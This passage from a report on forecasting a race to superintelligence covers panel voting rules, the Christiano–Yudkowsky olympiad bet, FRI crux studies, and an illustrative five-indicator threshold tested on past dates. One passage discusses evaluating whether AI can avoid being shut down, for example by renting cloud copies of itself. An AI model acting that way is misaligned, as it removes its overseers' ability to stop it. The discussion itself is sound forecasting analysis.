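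An AI judge is harder to trust on a race between AI companies, because one of those companies probably built the judge. The parties could use models from three rival developers and require two to agree, though models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. They should also fix the instructions and model versions in advance, because an update could change the verdict. Even then, the chosen versions may no longer be available when the parties need them. It seems safest to have AI models collect the evidence and people make the ruling.

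### Rules for a panel

A small panel looks like the best of these options for a threshold that needs judgement, provided its rules are stricter than the ones OpenAI and Microsoft announced.

The parties should name the panel's members and their replacements at the start, because resignations can change the share of votes in favour without anyone changing their mind. If four of ten members think the threshold has been crossed and two of the others resign, the share in favour rises from 40% to 50%. Turnover is likely, because AI companies hire many of the people who would make good judges. The parties should also exclude anyone who works for a company in the race.

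**A supermajority.** Suppose each of the panel's nine members judges the evidence correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. The table shows how often the panel errs under three voting rules. In the last column, three members vote yes regardless of the evidence.

| Votes needed | False alarms | Misses | False alarms with three biased members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 2% | 2% | 34% |
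| 6 of 9 | 0.3% | 9% | 10% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.03% | 26% | 2% |

If all nine members are impartial, few rules do better than a simple majority, and requiring seven votes means missing a quarter of real crossings. A supermajority is useful because some members may not be impartial. Three members determined to vote yes can produce a false alarm a third of the time under majority rule, but only about one time in fifty if the panel needs seven votes. Requiring seven votes also makes it easier for three members determined to vote no to block a correct ruling, so the parties should choose it only if they fear false alarms more than misses. Real panels will do worse than this under either rule, because members read the same reports and tend to make the same mistakes.

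Each member should explain their vote in writing before seeing anyone else's. The explanations show whether a member voted "no" because the evidence fell short or because they understood the wording differently. LEAP also collects written rationales, and one critic of its report found them more interesting than the percentages because they showed why panellists disagreed.

If a panel votes by secret ballot on a set date, such as the first Monday of every quarter, no member has to raise the alarm alone, and no company can put off the vote by declining to declare anything. However, the ruling could come up to three months late. That hardly matters with a lead time of ten years, but with a lead time of six months it could use up half the warning, so a panel that expects a short lead time should vote every month.

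## Getting forecasters who disagree to accept the same test

People who disagree must accept a test before a panel can rule on it, and they may fail to find one even when they all want to. In the autumn of 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been arguing about AI for years, looked for a bet that would separate their views on how fast AI will take off. They found only one worth making, about a mathematics competition for school students.

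### Two theories that agree about next year

Christiano expected a gradual takeoff. He thought AI products would start out poor and improve, investors would put trillions of dollars into them, and economic growth would pick up well before anyone built a system that could take over the world. Yudkowsky expected fairly ordinary growth until very near the end. He thought the decisive system might be an odd prototype that few people had invested in, just as most of the money going into transport at the time contributed little to the Wright brothers' aeroplane.

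These theories make nearly the same predictions about next year but very different ones about the last few months before superintelligence. Christiano offered to bet on any subject in AI, science or technology. Yudkowsky doubted that this would help, because each thought his own theory fitted the everyday world. If Yudkowsky pointed to a steady trend, both would expect it to continue. On most questions about the near future, both would look up what good forecasters thought and roughly agree with them.

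Christiano and Yudkowsky also had unequal chances of collecting on a bet. One candidate bet was on whether world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Christiano would win as soon as that happened, but Yudkowsky would win only when the world ended without it. Christiano thought they shouldn't settle on a bet until Yudkowsky had some way to come out ahead.

Each also misjudged what the other expected. Yudkowsky thought that $10 trillion spent on training a single model, or fairly ordinary programmers earning $10m a year, would suggest Christiano was right. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano replied that he didn't expect many such programmers either, and that spending on that scale would come only after people had faced the danger from AI.

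Yudkowsky suggested that if AI proved the Riemann hypothesis before it had much effect on world growth, this would fit his theory better than Christiano's. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that AI would prove it before the world economy was growing by a sustained 7% a year, but added that such a proof wouldn't surprise him much, and they moved on without betting. In November 2026, with world growth far below 7%, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. A bet would have favoured Yudkowsky, though the two might have disputed whether this was the "automated proof" Christiano had spoken of. Mowshowitz's "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026) reports Alpöge's account that he guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the finish.

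Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever idea improved results more than quadrupling the computing power would. Yudkowsky tried to imagine how they would settle a bet on this. Suppose a laboratory released a superb translation program in 2023, along with a chart showing that it matched the previous best with a twelfth of the computing power. A critic could object that the previous best was a year old, or that the new program included some unrelated improvement. More likely, the laboratory wouldn't publish such a chart.

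Some of their readers tried the same exercise. One predicted that by 2026 a reputable institution would credit AI with adding at least 0.5% to American or world GDP. Another soon found a 2019 article that cited an estimate by the accounting firm PwC that AI had added $2 trillion the year before, more than 2% of world output. The prediction had therefore come true before it was made, without teaching anyone anything about AI.

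### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be capable of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano first said 4%, then raised his figure to 8% after looking through ten years of past papers and seeing how often solving four of the six problems was enough for gold. He kept 4% for a separate forecast, that AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the competitions from 2022 to 2025.

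They staked reputation instead of money. Christiano measured it in bits, where one bit doubles the weight that an onlooker gives to one forecaster compared with the other. The transfer is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities for what happened:

- If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8), or 1 bit.
- If it didn't, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit.

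Yudkowsky stood to gain more because he had backed the less likely outcome. One reader thought doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too much for a question neither man had put much effort into. Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage into a footnote.

The most useful part of the post is the list of what Christiano would concede. A gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard", or very sudden, takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. Silver or bronze would not change either estimate, and a gold won without solving the hardest problems would raise both by less.

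That last case is roughly what happened. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that in July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved the first five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that only Google had officially entered and had its result certified, while three former medallists marked OpenAI's answers. Christiano confirmed that he had lost, and Manifold resolved its market on the bet as "yes".

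Christiano could have disputed the result more, because he and Yudkowsky had never quite agreed on the wording. Yudkowsky had described a capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano had described an AI built before the competition. In a comment on Manifold's market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano wrote that if a company managed gold on the 2025 paper late in the year, Yudkowsky might claim victory and he might not, since they "just weren't predicting the same event". The medals came in July, which satisfied both versions.

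Another condition would have reversed the result by disqualifying two unreleased models with gold-medal scores. Yudkowsky gave his 16% in reply to a Metaculus forecast of 8%, which was for a challenge that required the developer to publish the AI before the first day of the competition. Yudkowsky called this requirement a foolish obstacle and Christiano didn't care about it either, so they left it out.

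Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem held up because he had specified which problem would count. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system solved problem 6, usually the hardest. But his forecast used problem 3 instead in any year when problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. That was the case in 2024, and the system failed on problem 3. It had also taken much longer than the contestants were allowed.

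The comment on Manifold set other rules in advance. The AI had to submit one proof per problem within the contestants' time limit, and a company couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best. After the medals, the mathematician Terence Tao gave a good reason for such rules. A team of students who might miss bronze under normal conditions could reliably reach gold if their leader gave them several days, picked the best of six answers, or quietly withdrew the team whenever it failed.

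It is less clear what the bet showed. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than any AI had solved. With slightly different problems, the same models might have won silver or achieved a perfect score. Christiano had warned from the start that the bet mostly tested one intuition and had little bearing on whether progress is continuous. When the market resolved, one reader admitted to having lost track of the original disagreement.

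### Eight weeks of argument

Christiano and Yudkowsky might have been an unusually difficult pair. In April and May 2023, FRI ran a similar but much more structured exercise. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI to work together for eight weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical concerned participant 31. They read background material, talked by video, and searched for cruxes, most of which would resolve by 2030.

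They disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

Even the fall from 25% to 20% had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. FRI found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the forecasts moved so little.

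The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find before 2030 that AI had certain abilities to act on its own, including avoiding being shut down. FRI expected the answer to narrow the gap for a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Even this question was worded so loosely that one reader couldn't tell whether an AI could "avoid being deactivated" by renting spare copies of itself from several cloud companies, or only by breaking into secured private computers, which is much harder.

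The groups' near-term expectations therefore explain little of their disagreement, and most of it may remain in 2030. They differed over how long AI would take to far exceed people, how often AI would develop dangerous goals, and how well society would respond. They also differed in how they reasoned, which no single measurement would settle. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from what has happened to other species since humans arrived.

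The groups were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, including harms short of extinction, and the concerned participants gave 40%. A large part of the dispute is therefore about timing. This is encouraging for a race threshold, because whether superintelligence is a few years away is also a question about timing. Evidence from the next two years should bear on that question more directly than on the state of the world in 2100.

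FRI also found that one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. FRI's researchers think this is mostly because a respected colleague's change of mind suggests new evidence. If so, a public concession by a well-known sceptic could persuade other sceptics more than the measurement that prompted it.

### Working out what a question is worth

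A good crux has to be both likely enough to happen and important enough to change minds. Value of information combines the two. It is the size of the update that a forecaster expects from learning the answer, averaged over the possible answers. Suppose a forecaster gives a claim probability p, and would change this to p₁ if some other question resolves "yes" and to p₀ if it resolves "no". If the chance of "yes" is c, one way to calculate the value is

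value = c(p₁ − p)² + (1 − c)(p₀ − p)²

A question's value is the improvement in Brier score that the forecaster expects from knowing the answer. The maximum is p(1 − p), the value of learning whether the claim itself is true, where p is the forecaster's current probability that it is. Some forecasters use a logarithmic version instead, which gives more weight to changes in very small probabilities.

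Suppose two forecasters, Elena and Femi, are considering whether METR will report by the end of 2027 that two leading companies are both making AI progress at three times their old rate. Elena thinks ASI will probably arrive by the end of 2030, and Femi doubts it.

| | Elena | Femi |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of ASI by the end of 2030 | 60% | 10% |
| Chance that METR reports this | 50% | 20% |
| Probability of ASI if it does | 80% | 30% |
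| Probability of ASI if it doesn't | 40% | 5% |
| Value of information | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Share of the maximum | 17% | 11% |

Elena's value is 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.04, out of a possible 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Femi's is 0.2 × 0.2² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.01, out of a possible 0.09.

A question about a more dramatic event can have much less value. Suppose Elena would raise her forecast from 60% to 99% if a company demonstrated ASI next month, but thinks there is only a 1% chance of that. The question's value is about 0.0015, less than 1% of the maximum, because the answer will almost certainly be "no" and a "no" would barely change her forecast.

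Two people can also learn a lot from a question without moving closer together. Elena and Femi start 50 points apart. If METR reports the speed-up, they move to 80% and 30%, still 50 points apart. If it doesn't, they move to 40% and 5%, and the gap narrows to 35. The expected gap is 42.5 points using Elena's probability that METR will report the speed-up, and 38 using Femi's. Opponents should therefore use both people's probabilities to calculate the expected gap, as well as working out the value of information.

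McCaslin and colleagues built their study, also for FRI, around value of information. Their 24 interviewees first estimated the chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100. They then named events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change their estimate, sometimes assuming that an earlier event had already happened. These events form a "conditional tree", in which each event branches into what might follow. Eight superforecasters estimated how each answer to the resulting 75 questions would change their minds.

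The researchers then compared 13 of these questions with the 10 AI questions that had the most forecasters on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the 10. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in forty). Among questions resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but there were so few forecasters that this result could easily be due to chance.

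The best question for 2030 asked about what the researchers called "administrative disempowerment". It would resolve "yes" if, for example, AI systems in some country froze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year. The question scored 3.55% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the platforms. That is a big improvement, but it still leaves nearly all of the uncertainty.

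The factor of nine is also limited because it comes from the ratings of eight people who were relatively sceptical about AI risk. Experts seemed to learn more from questions about advanced capabilities and alignment, while the superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm. This difference matters more than the average score for a threshold that both sides have to accept, because a list written by either group alone would probably include many questions that the other would not find useful.

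The method also takes a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future. Two opponents who already know each other's views could do the whole exercise in an afternoon.

### Paying someone who expects the end of the world

A person who expects catastrophe may have no use for the winnings from a bet, even if the question is a good one. Early in 2025 Vasco Grilo, who writes about effective altruism, offered to bet $10,000 at even odds that Metaculus would not recognise superintelligent AI by the end of 2028. One reader replied that a dollar would be worth far less to him after such an announcement, perhaps by orders of magnitude, because most of the decisions he hoped to influence would already have been made.

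If a dollar after ASI is worth a tenth of a dollar today, someone who gives ASI a 60% chance has a 60% chance of gaining $1,000 in today's money and a 40% chance of losing $10,000, for an average loss of $3,400. They would need to be 91% confident to break even. Another reader pointed out that believers would also need Metaculus to survive and to recognise ASI promptly. If ASI arrived in 2027 and the site didn't acknowledge it until 2030, Grilo would win the bet despite having been badly wrong.

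The doubter usually solves this by paying first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 2030. In 2024 Grilo made a larger bet of this kind with Greg Colbourn, who thought AGI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to end in doom. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo or a charity of his choice €20,000, adjusted for inflation.

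Colbourn appears to break even if he thinks the chance of extinction by then is 50%, but several people told him that he had just taken out a bad loan. Repaying double after about three and two-thirds years amounts to 21% annual interest above inflation, and he was already borrowing against cryptocurrency at around 10%. Someone who expects the world to end doesn't expect to repay a bank either, so pessimism is no reason to prefer the bet. Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him without a steady income, that his crypto loans carried their own risks, and that he mainly wanted to show publicly that he meant what he said. That aim is respectable, but it means outsiders can't infer his probability from the odds.

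Elena and Femi can use the same arithmetic to find a fair price. Suppose Femi gives Elena $1,000 now, and she repays a larger sum at the end of 2029 unless ASI has made money worthless by then. All amounts are adjusted for inflation.

- Femi could earn 5% a year elsewhere, which would turn $1,000 into $1,158. He thinks there is a 98% chance that money will still matter and a 90% chance that Elena will pay, so he needs a repayment of at least $1,158 / (0.98 × 0.9), or about $1,310.
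- Elena thinks there is only a 60% chance that money will still matter. If she values a dollar now as much as a dollar then, she can promise up to $1,000 / 0.6, or about $1,670.
- If Elena can borrow at 8% a year, however, a bank would want only $1,260 back, so she should refuse anything above that.

Any repayment between $1,310 and $1,670 suits both forecasters if no loan is available, but if a loan is available, no repayment suits them both, even though they disagree enormously about the future.

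Femi's 90% is also hard to guarantee. Colbourn was willing to stake up to $250,000 and had several offers, but he struggled to find a way to secure the repayment. He had been told that a contract backed by his house probably wouldn't be enforceable. He could have left the money with a third party, but then it would have been better to give it directly to PauseAI. Grilo accepted the risk because of what he knew about Colbourn. The bet was worthwhile for Grilo if he expected to get at least 60% of the repayment, and he expected 90%.

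Short contracts avoid most of these problems. Elena sees a 40% chance that money becomes worthless within three years, which is about 4% per quarter if the risk is constant. If she and Femi bet each quarter on the next published measurement, such as a company's acceleration factor, she has a 96% chance, by her own estimate, of being able to spend any winnings, instead of 60%. Neither has to trust the other with much money for long, and they can adjust the terms as they learn.

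Forecasters can break up long-running questions in the same way. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the creator of the Manifold market worried that traders wouldn't tie up their funds for years, and suggested a second market on the first one's price a few weeks later. Such a market pays out early, but it rewards people for predicting other traders' opinions, which may lag behind the evidence. Short contracts of any kind also need something to measure along the way, so they are not much help to someone who, like Yudkowsky in 2021, expects few distinctive signs before the end.

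Staking reputation costs nothing to set up and requires no collateral, so it is the natural choice for public figures. As with money, a win may come too late to be worth much, though this is less of a problem for reputation. Yudkowsky remarked that having Christiano declare him right six months before the end would have a little value, and Christiano replied that he cared a lot about those six months.

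### A procedure for two opponents

Most of these failures happened because the parties skipped a step or took it too late. Two people who disagree about whether a race to superintelligence is imminent could agree on a test by taking the following steps.

1. Each writes down, without seeing the other's answers, what they expect over the next two years, with probabilities. Each then describes what they think the other expects, and the other corrects it. This would have told Yudkowsky early on that Christiano wasn't predicting a $10 trillion training run.

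2. Each proposes about five events that would move them towards the other's view. An opponent who can't think of any should say so at this point, because no threshold will change their mind.

3. For every event, both write down the three numbers in Elena and Femi's table: its probability, and the probability of the main claim with and without it. They drop events that would teach one of them almost nothing or that leave the gap between them unchanged. Several modest events are safer than one big one, as the olympiad's choice of problems showed.

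4. They swap roles and attack the wording. The doubter looks for a cheap way to cross the threshold with no race behind it, and the believer looks for a real race that wouldn't cross it. They also check that nothing has crossed it already. Then they each rule separately on a few invented borderline cases, such as a proof that a mathematician guided for part of the way, and rewrite the text wherever their rulings differ.

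5. Each writes a public statement of what they will concede if the threshold is crossed, and what they will concede if the deadline passes without a crossing. Femi might write, "If METR reports this, I will put ASI by 2030 at 30%, stop calling the race a marketing story and support compulsory reporting by AI companies." Elena might write, "If it doesn't, I will go down to 40% and stop telling people that they have three years left." They should include partial results, as Christiano did for a gold medal without the hardest problem.

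6. They check that the concessions add up. The two new probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, have to average out to the current one. Christiano's do if a failure to win gold would have lowered his 25% to 23.7%, since 0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × 23.7% is 25%. A believer who would become more confident if the threshold is crossed, and would not budge if it isn't, has made a mistake or isn't really taking a risk.

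7. They name a judge, a source for each measurement and a date for the ruling, and choose the stakes. If one of them expects catastrophe, the other pays first or they use quarterly contracts. The amount should be small enough that the loser will pay without a lawsuit.

8. If they still can't find a test, they publish that result, along with their forecasts for the next two years. Christiano made the case for this in 2021. If two theories predict the same near future, he argued, then neither side can point to that future afterwards and say that it proved them right.

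## A complete threshold, written out and tested on past dates

Two opponents who followed those steps might write a threshold like the one below. It is an example made for this report, and no forecasting platform has published it.

### The question and its clauses

**The illustrative question is whether an imminent race to superintelligence is under way on the ruling date.** The answer is yes if at least three of the five indicators hold and at least one of those is company racing or state racing. After the first yes, the answer does not change.

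| Indicator | Cut-off | Source | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | For at least one model, the 95% interval for the 50% time horizon on software tasks lies wholly above 4 hours | METR's published estimates | Any time before the ruling |
| Acceleration | An outside evaluator with access to internal data puts a leading company's acceleration factor at 1.75 or more, against a fixed baseline of at least 12 months | The evaluator's public report | The 12 months before the ruling |
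| Company racing | Two leading companies have dropped a published promise to pause, test or secure dangerous models because of rivals, or made it depend on what rivals do | Dated versions of company policies | The 24 months before the ruling |
| State racing | The US or China budgets at least 0.1% of its GDP a year for a programme whose stated aim is ASI, or bans the public release of leading models' weights and gives a rival's progress towards ASI as the reason | Budgets, laws and official notices | In force on the ruling date |
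| Expert opinion | The median date for machines that outperform people at every task is no more than ten years away | The large survey of AI researchers that RAND's review cites | The latest edition |

The leading companies are the five whose best models score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Nine named judges vote on each indicator separately on the first Monday of every month. An indicator holds if at least six judges say it does.

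1. If a source stops publishing, or a company ends an evaluator's access, the last ruling on that indicator stands for 12 months. After that the indicator doesn't hold unless the parties have agreed on a new source.
2. If a benchmark saturates, the judges still use the lower end of the published interval. Once capability holds, it goes on holding.
3. If a company redacts evidence, the judges accept the evaluator's published best guess, as long as the evaluator saw the evidence and the company couldn't change the conclusions. "Around twice" counts as 2.
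4. A company's announcement that it has or hasn't crossed its own threshold doesn't count. Every term keeps the meaning it had when the parties signed.
5. If a source corrects a figure within 60 days of a ruling, the judges vote again. Later corrections change nothing.
6. If fewer than six judges vote yes on an indicator, it doesn't hold that month. The judges publish every vote, with reasons.

The answer doesn't depend on whether ASI arrives. A companion question would ask whether it arrives within three years of the first yes.

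### Reasons for the cut-offs

The capability condition uses the lower end of METR's interval because the upper end has become nearly meaningless. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 came with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. A nearly saturated test can still show that a model has passed a lower mark, but not how far the model's ability exceeds the test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. The four-hour mark is half a working day, but no theory favors it over other values.

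The acceleration cut-off is 1.75, the lowest number that rounds to 2 to the nearest half, so an estimate of "around twice" meets it. Only one company needs to reach the cut-off, because a company that automated its own research could pull ahead of the rest.

The company racing condition uses written promises because anyone can compare two dated documents. It requires two companies because one might change its policy for private reasons. The state racing condition covers a race between governments, which could happen even if companies keep their promises.

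Expert opinion is the slowest indicator, included because neither the AI companies nor METR produce it. The parties have to fix the questionnaire as well as the cut-off. Sarma and colleagues note that a change of framing can shift the median by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same, which is at least as long as the whole ten-year window.

### What the clauses guard against

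Carefully written questions can still turn out to be flawed, and Bosse and colleagues measured how often. In the autumn of 2025 their system turned 2,500 texts, most of them news articles, into 14,073 questions about events due by the end of December. Language models graded the questions and kept only those with top marks for quality, clarity and ease of resolution. After the system removed duplicates, 1,499 questions were left, about one in nine of the original total. In January 2026 three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave a further opinion on the 131 questions where the copies disagreed.

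An expert forecaster then checked 100 randomly chosen questions. Three had no valid answer, and the system had identified only one of those. It had also answered two others wrongly, for four errors in all. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their questions need annulling and that the system gets 4.9% of its rulings wrong. They compare the 3.9% with about 8% on Metaculus, but with so few questions checked, the true rate for their questions could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. Outside forecasters who rated 149 of the questions rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and called another 17% trivial or uninteresting.

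In all three annulled cases, the data wasn't available. In one, a US government shutdown had stopped officials from collecting it, and in the other two, the named source didn't publish the figure. If each of the five race indicators had an independent 3.9% chance of losing its data this way, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.961⁵, or 18%. Those questions also ran for only about three months, and sources have more time to disappear when a threshold has to last for years. Clause 1 addresses this problem and also stops a company from disabling the acceleration indicator by ending the evaluators' access.

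Web pages that have changed since the period in question also cause trouble. One question asked whether a US department had listed certain grants within a given period. Gemini ruled from the current page, while Claude, in some runs, found archived copies from the right dates. The parties to a race question should save a copy of every source on the day they sign, because company documents change quickly. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's stock market filing, dated 26 October, 2 November and 10 November. The last one drops a sentence saying that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding its acceleration threshold.

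The same filing shows why clause 4 ignores what companies announce about themselves. On 9 November, the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 said that Anthropic didn't consider that model to have met the threshold. The next day's filing said that Anthropic had met it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about one model and the second is about the company's direction. But two people who had bet on opposite sides of Anthropic's own verdict could each have cited a document from that week as proof of winning. The definition had also changed. The 2025 policy measured effective training compute, whereas the July 2026 version compares overall progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, according to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

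When evidence is redacted, trusting the evaluator is better than the alternative of trusting the company's public summary. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's public August report put the speed-up below 2, but that the private version added that a factor above 2 seemed plausible. Under Clause 3, an evaluator qualifies only if it is free to publish its main conclusions, as METR was.

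The situation clause 5 covers has already arisen with Opus 4.6. METR first reported a horizon of about 14.5 hours and later corrected it to about 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. If the cut-off had been 13 hours on the central estimate, the correction would have reversed a ruling.

Judges with the same access can also disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's threshold by 15 July. But Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models hadn't.

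Voting on each indicator separately can produce a yes when every judge would have answered no. Suppose all nine judges reject state racing and expert opinion. Three of them also reject capability, another three also reject acceleration, and the last three also reject company racing. Capability, acceleration and company racing then get six votes each, so the answer is yes, even though each judge accepted only two indicators. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. A single vote on the whole question would avoid it, but would bring back the vagueness the indicators are meant to remove. Publishing every vote at least lets readers see when it has happened.

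### How often three out of five goes wrong

Suppose there is no imminent race, and each indicator nevertheless holds 20% of the time, independently of the others. The plain rule, without the condition about racing, gives a false alarm if three, four or five of them hold together:

- exactly three: 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 5.12%
- exactly four: 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.64%
- all five: 0.2⁵ = 0.03%

The total is about 5.8%, much better than the 20% for any one indicator. If each indicator also fails to register a real race 20% of the time, the choice of rule looks like this:

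| Indicators needed | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 26% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% |

Requiring at least one racing indicator barely changes these figures. False alarms fall to 5.3% and misses rise to 7.8%. The requirement matters when ASI is near but nobody is racing, because the indicators for capability, acceleration and expert opinion should then usually hold, and correctly so. If each of those three holds 80% of the time and each racing indicator is still wrong 20% of the time, the plain rule announces a race in 65% of such cases. With the requirement, it does so in 33%. That is still a lot, and anyone who cares mainly about this error should require both racing indicators.

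These figures assume that the five indicators err independently. If they always err together, the false alarm rate is 20% whether the rule requires two, three or four of them. If they err together half the time and independently the other half, the rate for a rule requiring three is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5.8%, or about 13%.

The AI indicators could be wrong together for several reasons. Capability and acceleration both depend on tests that a computer can grade, so if AI is better at such tests than at real work, both will look too high. METR is also the named source for capability and, so far, the only outside group to have published the kind of estimate acceleration requires, so a mistake in its methods could affect both.

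Money and attention also link the indicators. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to beat each other's time horizons, while companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope that time horizons keep rising. A high score can therefore attract investment that helps produce the next one, and a rival that sees the score may decide it has no time to pause. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors.

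The indicators should all rise together in a real race, but a shared error could also make them rise together when there is no race. The best protection is to choose indicators with different sources and different weaknesses. This is the main reason to keep state racing and the survey in the list, even though both are slow.

### April 2022, April 2025 and December 2026

The three test dates are the month of Barnett and Besiroglu's bet in 2022, April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared, and the present. Lee gives a horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT in 2022. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) gives a horizon of 41 minutes for the best model at the end of 2024 and 2 hours 53 minutes for the best model METR had tested a year later, so the figure for April 2025 lies between them.

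| Indicator | April 2022 | April 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | No: about 30 seconds | No: between 41 minutes and 2 hours 53 minutes | Yes: 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 |
| Acceleration | No: no outside estimate | No: no outside estimate for any company | Yes: about 2 at Anthropic |
| Company racing | No | No: OpenAI only | Yes: OpenAI and Anthropic |
| State racing | No | No: a US commission had recommended a programme, but none existed | No: the Genesis Mission is too small and its aim is science |
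| Expert opinion | No: about 2060 | No: 2047 | No: 2047 |
| Number that hold | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Answer** | **No** | **No** | **Yes** |

The capability and company racing indicators were both met by April 2026, so the count stood at two for about seven months. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an essay from that spring, concluded that it was too early to tell, because the apparent speed-up might come from a single model with an unusually large training run. METR's report of 5 November supplied the missing indicator. The judges next vote on Monday 7 December, nearly five months after the date by which METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed its own threshold.

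This is a weak test of the question. Anyone who sets cut-offs in December 2026 already knows the year's figures and could choose cut-offs that produce either answer. METR's time horizons also didn't exist in April 2022, so a judge at the time would have had no source for assessing capability. The exercise does show that people can answer the question from public records, and that the threshold would not have been met in two earlier months when some forecasters were already worried.

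Nobody knows yet whether the two earlier answers were right. If ASI arrives before April 2028, it was less than three years away in April 2025, and a "no" for that month may have been a miss.

The April 2025 ruling on acceleration is also less clear than the table suggests. METR had noted that time horizons, which had been doubling every seven months, might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, or 1.4 to 2.3 times as fast. *METR Time Horizons* calls the estimate speculative because it rested on six data points, but reports that METR's January 2026 update confirmed the faster trend. With looser wording, an eager judge could have counted this as acceleration in April 2025 and been right about the trend.

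### Moving one cut-off

The answer is yes only if at least three of the five indicators hold. In December 2026 exactly three do, so if any one of them failed, the answer would be no.

| Change to the question | Effect in December 2026 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: interval above 8 hours instead of 4 | Opus 4.6 no longer qualifies | No, unless a newer model does |
| Acceleration: at least 2 on the AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index | The AECI factor of 1.9 falls short | No |
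| Acceleration: two companies instead of one | Only Anthropic qualifies | No |
| Company racing: the past 18 months instead of 24 | OpenAI's change of April 2025 is too old | No |
| State racing: 0.01% of GDP instead of 0.1% | The Genesis Mission may be large enough, but its aim is still science | Yes |
| Expert opinion: Metaculus instead of the survey | The early-2026 forecast of about 2033 is within ten years | Yes, with four |
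| Rule: four of five instead of three | Only three hold | No |

The 18-month window is the most uncomfortable row because changing it changes the answer, even though nothing about AI differs between the two versions and few people would argue over that number when drafting the question. Switching the expert source from the survey to Metaculus makes the answer more robust. Four indicators then hold, and the answer stays the same if any one of the others fails, except company racing. The rule would still require company racing because state racing doesn't hold.

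Judges could also disagree about the wording. On company racing, a judge might argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have stopped racing, since OpenAI has paused training and Anthropic has paused releases. That judge should probably still vote yes, because only written promises count under the current text. But the objection is reasonable, and a better draft might let a verified pause cancel the indicator.

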